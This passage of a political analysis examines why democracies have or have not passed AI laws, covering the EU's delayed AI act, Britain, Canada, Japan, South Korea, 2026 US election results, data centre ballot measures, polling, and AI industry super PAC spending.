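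Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only postponed the problem. Legislators could have rewritten the duties if they had agreed, but they mostly moved the dates, which suggests that they cared more about avoiding a chaotic start than about changing the law.

The promise of growth probably helped persuade the Commission to reopen the act, and the missing standards made a delay hard to oppose. If the standards are ready by the end of 2027 and the EU delays again, competitiveness will be the more likely reason.

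Elections play a smaller role in this case than is commonly argued. Voters don't directly elect the Commission, and the Parliament that approved the amendment isn't up for election until 2029. A party worried about the next national election may have pushed for the delay inside the Council, but EU officials care about competitiveness even when no election is near.

### Britain's missing bill

In Britain, the Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* noted a year later that the government had not kept that promise. Andy Burnham has since replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and Britain still has no such law.

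British ministers have given several reasons for not legislating on AI. Peter Kyle, then the technology minister, emphasised seizing AI's opportunities when he introduced a plan for it in January 2025. In the autumn of 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was unnecessary. He said Britain lacked the power supply and data centres to build it, and copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) said the copyright claim overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed work risks being sued by the copyright owners, which is different from being forbidden to train it. Narayan's argument also doesn't address models built abroad and sold in Britain.

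On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the best models if it passed a law that slowed or regulated frontier AI, and that no country could pass one alone. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Officials feared that the government's AI Security Institute might lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*.

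British ministers fear that companies will withhold their products, not their investment. That fear gives foreign companies structural power over a government even if they employ few people in the country. The threat may be weaker than Reynolds suggests, because a company that left Britain would lose customers. But Britain has fewer than 70 million people and the EU has about 450 million, so Britain has less bargaining power than the EU.

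The government's other actions don't entirely fit this fear. Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own systems (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A week later the government proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill and presented it as a way to learn how incidents involving AI happen (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause as a broad power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. If Smith is right, ministers were seeking a binding power over the same companies that Reynolds thought Britain could not regulate alone.

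The MPs' committee used growth to argue for a law. It said AI's benefits depend on people and businesses using it, which they won't do if they don't trust it. Its recommendations included legal powers to examine models before release and to stop their use. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, belong to the governing party. So politicians who share a party and a wish for growth can still disagree about whether to limit AI companies.

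### Canada, Japan and South Korea

Canada came close to passing a binding AI law. In 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have put duties on "high-impact" systems and allowed fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue for the worst offences. The bill was still in committee in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced a plan to resign and suspended Parliament, which ended every unfinished bill. The promise of growth may help explain why the next government didn't simply bring the bill back, although it wasn't what ended it. Evan Solomon, the new minister for AI, said in June 2025 that Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" so that the economy could benefit.

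Japan chose a weaker kind of AI law from the start, one without penalties. In early 2024 a working group in the governing party had outlined duties for the makers of the largest models, with penalties for companies that broke them. But the act that parliament passed in May 2025 mainly promotes research and use. The government can investigate harmful cases and offer guidance, and companies are asked to cooperate. Ministers said they wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

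South Korea depends on technology exports as much as almost any democracy, and its government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Its National Assembly still passed a binding law, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024. The act took effect in January 2026 and requires companies to label some AI-generated content and to manage the risks of very large models and high-impact uses. The largest fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, whereas the EU can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The South Korean government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

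| | Promise | Growth argument used by ministers or officials | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | A comprehensive binding law, passed in 2024 | Simpler rules would make Europe more competitive | High-risk rules delayed by 12 to 16 months, model rules kept, a new ban added |
| **United Kingdom** | Binding rules for makers of the most powerful models | AI would bring growth, and a law could cost Britain access to the best models | No law on frontier models |
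| **Canada** | Duties and large fines for high-impact AI | Too much attention to regulation would keep the economy from benefiting | The bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| **Japan** | A governing-party outline with penalties for makers of large models | Japan should be the easiest place to develop and use AI | A law without penalties |
| **South Korea** | A general AI law covering both promotion and safety | The country should become a top-three AI power | A binding law with small fines and a grace period of at least a year |

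Ministers talked about growth in all five places, including the two that passed binding laws, so such talk is a poor guide to whether a democracy will act. It may be a better guide to how strong the law will be, because the Japanese and South Korean governments both paired ambitious plans for AI with weak or missing penalties. Five cases are too few to settle this, and Japan's approach may have another cause, since it has long preferred guidance to punishment in other industries too.

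### When technology shares fell

The American elections of November 2026 directly tested the markets' power over politicians. Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and share prices rose the next day because the result was clear. Share prices fell sharply on 5 November because investors feared that the new Congress and the states would regulate AI and restrict data centres. Local voters had just opposed data centres in nearly every ballot measure on the subject. The Nasdaq, a share index with many technology companies, lost more than 5%, and investors lost over $2 trillion in a day, according to NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026).

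A fall like this could frighten legislators because many ordinary Americans own AI shares through their pensions. It could also reduce growth, because people who feel less wealthy tend to spend less. Econbrowser calculated that a drop of about 7% in the broader S&P 500 index between June and December would be enough to stop household wealth from growing in 2026.

So far there is little sign of a retreat. The day after the fall, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) wrote in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that they expected Congress to seriously consider policies it had previously ignored, such as bans on new data centres and liability for harm caused by AI. They expected the Democrats to split over which to support, and one party insider told them, "There is no plan." Such disagreement could stop legislation as effectively as fear of the markets could. But a month later, members of Congress were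 promoting the three bills on blocking dangerous models.

This is only a partial test, because the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027 and a politician risks much less by proposing a bill than by passing one. A one-day fall in share prices also puts only mild pressure on legislators. They would come under more pressure if companies cancelled data centres and laid off builders.

The fall counts against part of the common argument. Investors with a lot of money at stake thought an election had made limits more likely. They may have been wrong about what Congress will do, and technology shares had already done poorly that year. But if investors had been confident that elected politicians would always protect AI companies, the election result would have given them much less reason to sell.

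### Growth and rivalry

Ministers use the word "competitiveness" for both growth and rivalry with other countries, so the two concerns are easy to confuse. One way to separate them is to ask whether a minister would still object to a limit if every other country adopted it too. A minister worried about rivals would have much less reason to object, but one worried about growth still would, since the limit might make the country poorer than it could have been.

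Reynolds's objection would mostly disappear if the United States and China both required independent tests, because a company could not avoid them by leaving Britain. Reynolds also told the BBC that much of the AI race was about competition between the two countries. Burnham has promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to develop a global code for AI, which makes sense if the obstacle is that no country wants to go first. Solomon's concern about missing the economic benefits could remain even under a worldwide agreement.

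In his report, Draghi measures Europe's weakness against America and China, but he also treats slow growth as a danger in itself, because Europe needs growth to pay for pensions, defence and action on the climate.

American politicians have cited both competition with China and the risk of economic harm in debates over AI. The AI Now Institute points out that in October 2024 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called for investment in AI to strengthen the country's position against China. In August 2024, eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to California's governor that a bill on the most advanced models could harm "the innovation economy of California". They predicted specific economic damage from a specific limit, but the governor said he vetoed the bill because it singled out models by size and ignored how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a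 milder law.

A treaty could remove much of a government's fear of rivals, which might change its mind about regulating AI. It would do less to persuade a minister who simply believes that regulation makes a country poorer, because the important question for that minister is whether the belief is true.

### Do AI rules reduce growth?

Nobody can yet measure the effect of the EU's rules for high-risk AI, because companies don't have to follow them until the end of 2027. The claim that these rules would damage the economy is a forecast, and so is the British committee's claim that safeguards would help the economy by increasing trust.

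The closest evidence comes from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. These large effects support the fear that broad rules discourage small companies. They are weaker evidence about limits on frontier models, because the privacy law covered almost every business that handled personal data, while a frontier law might cover a dozen companies that can easily afford lawyers.

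Suppose a limit on those companies cut AI's contribution to American growth by a tenth. If AI contributes 0.73 percentage points, as the Federal Reserve economists estimate, growth would fall by roughly 0.07 points, from 2.1% to slightly over 2.0%. The fall would be roughly 0.13 points using Slok's estimate of 1.3. A ban that ended the building boom could reduce growth by about ten times as much, not counting any fall in share prices or recovery in home building.

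These short-term costs don't include the value of products and discoveries that a delay would postpone, which could be worth far more than the construction. They also don't account for accidents that a rule might prevent. The costs depend heavily on the kind of limit, since a disclosure requirement costs a developer far less than a blocked release.

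## Do voters punish or reward politicians who want to limit AI companies?

The promise of economic growth has not made AI popular with American voters. Only 26% feel positive about it and 46% feel negative, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. Politicians who go easy on AI companies because they fear losing votes may therefore have misjudged voters. That depends on whether people who dislike AI also want limits on AI companies, and whether they care enough to vote on the issue.

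### What people tell pollsters

In a poll published in October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. A similar share wanted it to protect workers, according to a summary by AP-NORC, the research centre that ran the poll (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Slightly fewer than half thought competing with China was that important, while most thought economic growth was. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them important.

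In the spring of 2025, Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological rivalry. Given two options, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. A blunter question in *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in September 2025, produced a similar split, with 76% putting safety first and 12% putting innovation first. Republicans chose safety by 73% to 18%.

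Neither question mentioned a loss that respondents would feel. Slower AI development would not obviously make anyone poorer this year, and support would probably fall if the question mentioned unemployment or pensions. Support also depends on how strict the limit is. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and only 27% wanted a pause. These are Trump's most loyal voters, so the electorate as a whole may be more willing to pause. More than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI in a survey that Mousicos reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

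Support for rules is at least as broad in Britain and Canada, whose governments have not passed them. In January 2025 YouGov polled more than 2,000 British adults for Control AI, a group that campaigns for strict limits, and 87% backed a law that would make developers prove their systems safe before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which don't campaign for such a law, asked 3,513 UK residents a milder question, and 88% thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. In Canada, the polling firm Leger surveyed about 1,500 people in August 2025, and 85% said governments should regulate AI.

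British and Canadian ministers could disregard majorities of this size because few people were likely to change their vote over the issue, as Culpepper's work on quiet politics would predict. People who want rules also don't necessarily dislike AI. In 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup polled, more adults felt positive than negative about it (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026). Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that excitement and nervousness were almost equal worldwide, and that the same people often felt both.

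A survey experiment can come closer to showing whether a politician would gain votes by adopting a policy than simply asking people whether they like it. Researchers show people pairs of invented candidates and randomly vary whether each candidate wants to limit AI companies, along with party, tax policy and other traits. Because the positions are assigned at random, any difference in how often people choose candidates with each position measures the effect of the position itself. Real elections involve actual votes, but they never separate the effect of a candidate's position from that of other traits as clearly.

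### The data centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reported that they approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) instead found 47 measures and the same single win, while Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) gave the industry two wins out of 41.

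Most of Lundry's 47 measures were decided by wide margins, and the side that wanted restrictions took 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes cast. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council had rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centres. Residents forced a vote by petition and overturned the rezonings with about 80% of the vote, although the developer's deal had reportedly already fallen through.

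Towns like Wilmington are not a fair sample of the country, because a measure often reaches the ballot only where opponents have organised. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities nationally and in every Senate battleground also opposed having a data centre built in their community. Lundry puts the national figure at 76%, and at 62% among Republicans.

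The size of the vote depended on what the measure asked for. These are Lundry's averages:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary halts, all in Maine | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a size or power threshold | 14 | 71% |
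| Rules of procedure that never mention data centres | 5 | 51% |
| Conditions on large data centres seeking tax breaks | 1 | 87% |

Voters were much less keen on procedures. In Harwood, about 75% of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved. In Grove City, Ohio, a requirement for a public vote on big developments passed with only 55%. Most laws on frontier AI also consist of procedures, such as audits, tests and incident reports, so they may win less support from voters than a ban on a building. Five measures, some of them in very small places, are weak evidence for this, but they give some reason to doubt that AI laws would win by the landslides seen elsewhere.

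### Why a local vote is weak evidence about frontier AI

Residents of a town that bans a data centre can still use AI models that run elsewhere, whereas a national limit on frontier models would affect what everyone can use. The town's voters are deciding who should live next to a large building, and opposition grows the closer it is to home. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town.

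Most of the reasons people give for opposing data centres have little to do with AI itself. TrueDot, a polling firm working for OpenAI, asked 1,952 registered voters in late October what worried them about data centres. Higher electricity bills came first at 23%, followed by harms from AI and strain on the grid at 15% each, and water use at 13%. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) also lists noise and land use. Someone who voted against a data centre for any of these reasons might still be happy for companies to train more capable models. In the CNBC poll, MAGA supporters opposed a data centre within ten miles of their home by 40% to 29%, but they preferred continued AI development to a pause by two to one.

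Dislike of AI probably added to the vote. The law professor Nathaniel Persily, whom Mills quotes, argued that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw the data centers. But nobody can tell from the ballots in Ohio how much of the vote came from fear of AI and how much from fear of higher power bills.

The votes may slow AI down regardless of what voters intended. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors on 4 November that temporary bans on data centres could affect about 45% of the country's planned expansion in capacity. A shortage of computing power would restrain frontier developers equally, whether they run careful safety tests or none.

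The local results are better evidence on whether voters reward growth. Data centres can bring jobs, investment and property tax revenue, but these voters turned them down, perhaps because they doubted that much of the benefit would reach them. In focus groups run by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, people described data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". The local voters did care about the economy, and they expected to pay for the industry's growth through their electricity bills.

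### Did AI decide the election?

Pollsters asked about the importance of AI in several ways, and their answers range from 1% to 57%.

| Poll | What it measured | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, October | Candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote "a lot" or "some", asked directly | 57% | Lundry |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress | 56% | Lundry |
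| TrueDot, October | Data centres influenced their vote, after a yes-or-no question first | 33% | Lundry |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were "crucial" | About 25% | Lundry |
| TrueDot, October | Data centres were the most important issue in their vote | 3% | Lundry |
| NBC poll, October | AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country | 3% | Reason |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI drove their vote | 1% | Mills |

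TrueDot randomly split its sample in half and asked each half a different question. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, which produced the figure of 57%. It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and then asked only those who said yes how much, which produced the figure of 33%. The difference of 24 percentage points comes entirely from the way the firm asked, since people asked how much something mattered tend to assume that it should have mattered somewhat. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but the random split makes the gap hard to dismiss.

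NBC's 56% therefore overstates AI's influence. In the same poll, 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. But questions that allow only one answer understate AI's influence, because a voter whose main issue is the cost of living may be thinking of the electricity bill.

Lundry concluded that the election was about affordability, and that data centres were the part of the problem voters could see and vote against. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, argued that it was a data centre election and that voters had punished Trump's party for praising them. Both accounts trace the anger to household costs. If they are right, economic voting hurt the industry. The president's party lost both houses of Congress even though the economy had just grown at its fastest pace in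 a year.

The results of individual races are hard to interpret because Democrats did well almost everywhere. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long controlled. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling the Republican, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and won by about five points. Gage's *The AI factions* (2026) warns that the effect of campaign money is hard to separate from that of a wave in which Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The same is true of campaign messages.

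Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to an analysis that Reason cites. Reason attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centres, which left voters seeing little difference between the candidates. Campaigns may also have used the issue more in places where Democrats were already weak, so the comparison can't show whether the message itself was at fault.

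Even a small group of voters can decide a very close race. Suppose that 3% of voters choose a candidate over data centres alone, and that four in five of them pick the one who wants limits. If they would otherwise have split evenly, that candidate's margin improves by 1.8 percentage points, which is too little to explain Brown's win. Most people had loyalties stronger than their views on data centres. CBS News found that most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but most Republican opponents still voted Republican.

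This evidence best fits Hashim's view that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Hashim still expected the election result to make strong AI laws much more likely, because the new Democratic majorities needed fewer compromises and legislators had less reason to fear the industry's campaign groups. A party that wins on another issue, such as grocery prices, can still use its majority to regulate AI.

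Politicians also act on what they believe about voters. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman with her own frontier AI bill, saw the ballot measures and exit polls as a clear message that Americans no longer wanted AI companies to set the rules (Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). The evidence doesn't support a reading that broad, but if enough of her colleagues share it, Congress could still pass a law.

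Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so the change didn't guarantee victory. Their shift suggests that both expected voters to punish support for the industry, whereas the common argument is that politicians are afraid to oppose it. However, the shift concerned data centres. On AI policy in general, neither party had a clear advantage to defend, since few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either was better at handling it.

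### Credit for preventing a disaster

The November votes were about costs that people could already see. Limits on frontier models are meant to prevent harms that mostly haven't happened, and voters have rarely rewarded politicians for prevention.

Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested this with natural disasters in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They compared federal disaster spending in each American county with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Some of the money was for relief after a flood or hurricane, and the rest was for preparedness, such as strengthening buildings beforehand. Their analysis accounted for each county's damage and usual political leanings.

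The president's party gained votes in counties where the government spent more on disaster relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of future damage. Governments spent about $3 billion a year on relief and less than $200 million on preparedness, which is consistent with these electoral incentives.

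The study is observational, and governments don't choose at random where to spend. Voters may also be uninformed rather than short-sighted. A family knows when it gets a relief cheque, but it may never learn that the government reinforced a bridge. A law on frontier AI could get more publicity than bridge repairs, particularly if an official used it to stop a famous company from releasing a model. Voters would then know that the law had kept a product from them, but they still wouldn't see the accident it had prevented.

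Healy and Malhotra measured voters' gratitude for what a government had already done. Candidates who promise to limit AI are offering to address a worry voters have now, and they may well gain votes for it. But if the limit works and nothing terrible happens, that worry may have faded by the next election, and an opponent can call the rule a needless expense.

### How long voters stay alarmed

An increase in public concern after a disaster can disappear within a year. In March 2010, 43% of Americans told Gallup that they put environmental protection ahead of energy production. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April, and by late May the share was 55%. By the following March it had fallen to 41%. The government had already lifted its temporary ban on deepwater drilling in October 2010. It also broke up the agency that had both promoted and policed offshore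 drilling, and that change remained in place after public concern fell.

Voters' gratitude for a good response fades more slowly. In *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (2011), Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller studied the flooding of the Elbe in August 2002, weeks before a German national election. The government's relief effort raised the ruling Social Democrats' vote share by about seven percentage points in the flooded areas. About a quarter of that gain remained at the 2005 election, and none remained by 2009. A government that handled an AI accident equally well might get some credit at the next election but could not count on any at the one after.

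Concern about data centres is too recent for anyone to know how long it will last. Reason calls them "a practical non-issue" as late as 2025. People get electricity bills every month, so this concern may last longer than alarm over a single accident, at least while prices stay high. Fear of losing control of AI has no such regular reminder. It could grow as models become more capable, or fade as people get used to warnings that haven't come true.

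This gives legislators who want limits on frontier AI a reason to act while the November results are fresh. The whole House and a third of the Senate face voters again in November 2028, and if public alarm about AI fades as fast as it did over Deepwater Horizon, it would be gone well before then.

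## What has the AI industry's election spending achieved?

Campaign money can still be available after public alarm has faded. Leading the Future, the largest campaign group opposing strict AI rules, is a network of *super PACs*, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Its main aim is *preemption*, a national AI law that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future finished the 2026 elections with just over $20 million unspent. The group has promised to return in 2028.

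### The crypto model

The network copied its method from the cryptocurrency industry. A super PAC collects enough money to frighten politicians, then spends heavily against a few critics to deter others. It also supports allies in both parties. Primaries suit this method because few people vote in them, and because in a district that one party dominates, the primary decides who goes to Congress. The advertisements need not mention the industry, and Fortune (2026) found that those from AI and crypto groups in the Illinois primaries of March 2026 seldom did. They were mostly about fighting President Trump.

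Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, put about $200 million into the 2024 elections, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Its best-known target was Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate's banking committee. Brown lost, Fairshake took credit, and in 2025 Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, digital currencies that usually track the dollar. CNBC presents the law as a result of the spending. But Trump carried Ohio by 11 points in the same election, so Brown might have lost anyway. When Brown ran again in 2026, the industry spent $64 million to stop him, but he won, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026).

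Fairshake still claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A committee can achieve a high success rate by choosing likely winners. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two were still waiting for a vote. That early record alone doesn't show that its spending helped. If a committee backed 25 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning without its help, and three more in even races, it could expect about 25 wins even if its money had no effect.

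### Who gave and who spent

Published totals for AI money in the 2026 elections differ widely because they count different things. The two largest groups said they had raised more than $200 million by July, CNBC reported. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports more than $180 million in donations by AI companies, executives and investors, including gifts to nonprofits that need not name their donors. The center campaigns for stricter rules on political money. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that committees focused on AI had raised $107 million by mid-August but had spent only $55.5 million of it on federal races. By early November, the tracker Stan cites put their spending at $79 million, and the one Gage uses put it at $72.3 million.

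Groups that want stricter rules spent most of the money. Gage puts their spending at $44.4 million, against $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side. These figures cover only Congress. KERA News' *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) describes committees that Meta funds in Texas and California to influence state AI policy, which the figures leave out.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The group had announced that the couple would give the same again in 2026, but in June Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to and felt terrible about the distraction it had caused them (Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).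 In October the group reported no new donations for the previous quarter. A spokesman for another donor, the investor Ron Conway, said Conway regretted giving (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has super PACs for both parties. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the same network, Public First Action, on condition that the money not go to elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift for public education frees other donations for campaigning. In the second quarter of 2026, the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to one of the super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to the network.

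Two newer groups attack candidates for being close to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance draws on tech workers and teachers' unions, and Democratic campaign veterans run Tomorrow Together.

### The race for New York's 12th district

Leading the Future chose to make an example of Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly and a former employee of the software company Palantir. Bores co-sponsored the state's RAISE Act, which requires AI developers to publish their safeguards and report safety incidents. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a congressional seat covering the middle of Manhattan, and a month later Leading the Future promised to stop him from winning.

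One of its first advertisements warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Others attacked Bores over $100,000 that a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto executive, had spent on his first campaign in 2022. Public First replied with advertisements praising Bores as a computer engineer who had stood up to large technology companies. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published in The Intercept, calculates that the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores, only about $8 million of it against him. Bores's other supporters included the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, whose super PAC spent $3.3 million, and a committee funded partly by staff of Anthropic and OpenAI. KERA News puts the total from all AI and technology groups at more than $29 million.

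On 23 June 2026 Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Lasher also supports a halt to new data centres, which Bores did not support. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

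The attacks may have helped Bores. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports regulation, as saying that Bores was polling below 10% before Leading the Future got involved. But Bores's allies spent more than twice as much as his attackers, so his rise may have come from their advertisements. Lasher was already the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind him. Nobody can separate the effect of the attacks from these other factors in a single race.

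The industry got more of what it wanted from the final text of the RAISE Act than from the election. Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken the bill's reporting duties and reduce its penalties before she signed it in December 2025. CNBC reports that Leading the Future then supported the law while still opposing Bores, who had wanted the stronger version. The group had threatened Bores shortly before Hochul made her changes, so fear of it could have played a part. But the changes also brought New York's law closer to California's, which would have appealed to a governor who wanted consistent rules.

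### The retreat before November

After the New York primary, the AI networks largely stayed out of close races. They had spent $50.7 million in primaries, but Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of the same analysis, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, less than a third of it in competitive races. Public First had spent $1.1 million.

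Observers told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public hostility to data centres and AI. In a poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said that support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to back a candidate. Guardrails Alliance paid for that poll, and most advertisements don't mention the AI backing that voters were asked about. Some of the retreat also has a more ordinary explanation. An industry that wants allies in both parties gains little from helping one beat the other in November, and general elections in close districts are expensive. But neither reason explains why donors stopped giving.

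Gage's guide lists how the groups did in the races that drew most attention:

| Group | What it did | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future** | Backed three Republicans in competitive races | All three lost |
| **Alliance for a Better Future**, which favours the AI industry | Backed three Republicans for the Senate | All three lost |
| **Public First**, Democratic arm | Backed four Democrats | All four won |
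| **Public First**, Republican arm | Backed five Republicans | Four lost and one won |
| **Tomorrow Together** | Opposed six candidates | All six lost |
| **Guardrails Alliance** | Opposed five candidates | All five lost |

The table leaves out safe seats, where Leading the Future's candidates won. The group's most expensive loss was in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million backing the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The two groups that only attacked candidates had ten targets between them, nine of them Republicans. They are often credited with 11 wins out of 11, but that counts Jon Husted in Ohio twice, because both groups opposed him.

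Party explains these results better than money does. Of the 11 supported Republicans in the table, only Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won, and whether the industry's friends or critics funded them made little difference. Public First backed candidates in both parties with the same donors and for the same cause, but did well only with Democrats. In Florida's 25th district, where the two big networks backed opposing candidates, the Democrat won with Leading the Future's support.

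### What money buys

Economists have long had trouble measuring what campaign money does, because donors prefer candidates who are likely to win. Steven Levitt's 1994 study of the House of Representatives dealt with this by comparing repeat races between the same two candidates, to see how their votes changed when their spending changed. An extra $100,000, in 1990 prices, raised a candidate's share of the vote by less than a third of a percentage point. Money may matter more in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels and often know little about the candidates.

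A super PAC can also succeed without changing any election result, if politicians avoid provoking it. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. At $8 million each, a $100 million fund would pay for about 12 campaigns like the one against Bores. Congress has 535 members, so the fund could influence most of them only through the signal.

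It is hard to tell whether the threat worked, because legislators leave no record when they decide not to write a bill. The visible signs suggest it faded. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said after the New York primary that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race after denouncing AI super PACs and resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. By October, Leading the Future had spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

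Fairshake may have been a poor model for AI companies. Few voters in 2024 had strong feelings about crypto, so a politician could please the industry with little risk of losing votes. Culpepper's work on quiet politics suggests that business does best on issues the public ignores, and a $29 million fight over one seat in Manhattan made AI harder to ignore. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue".

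### Lobbying

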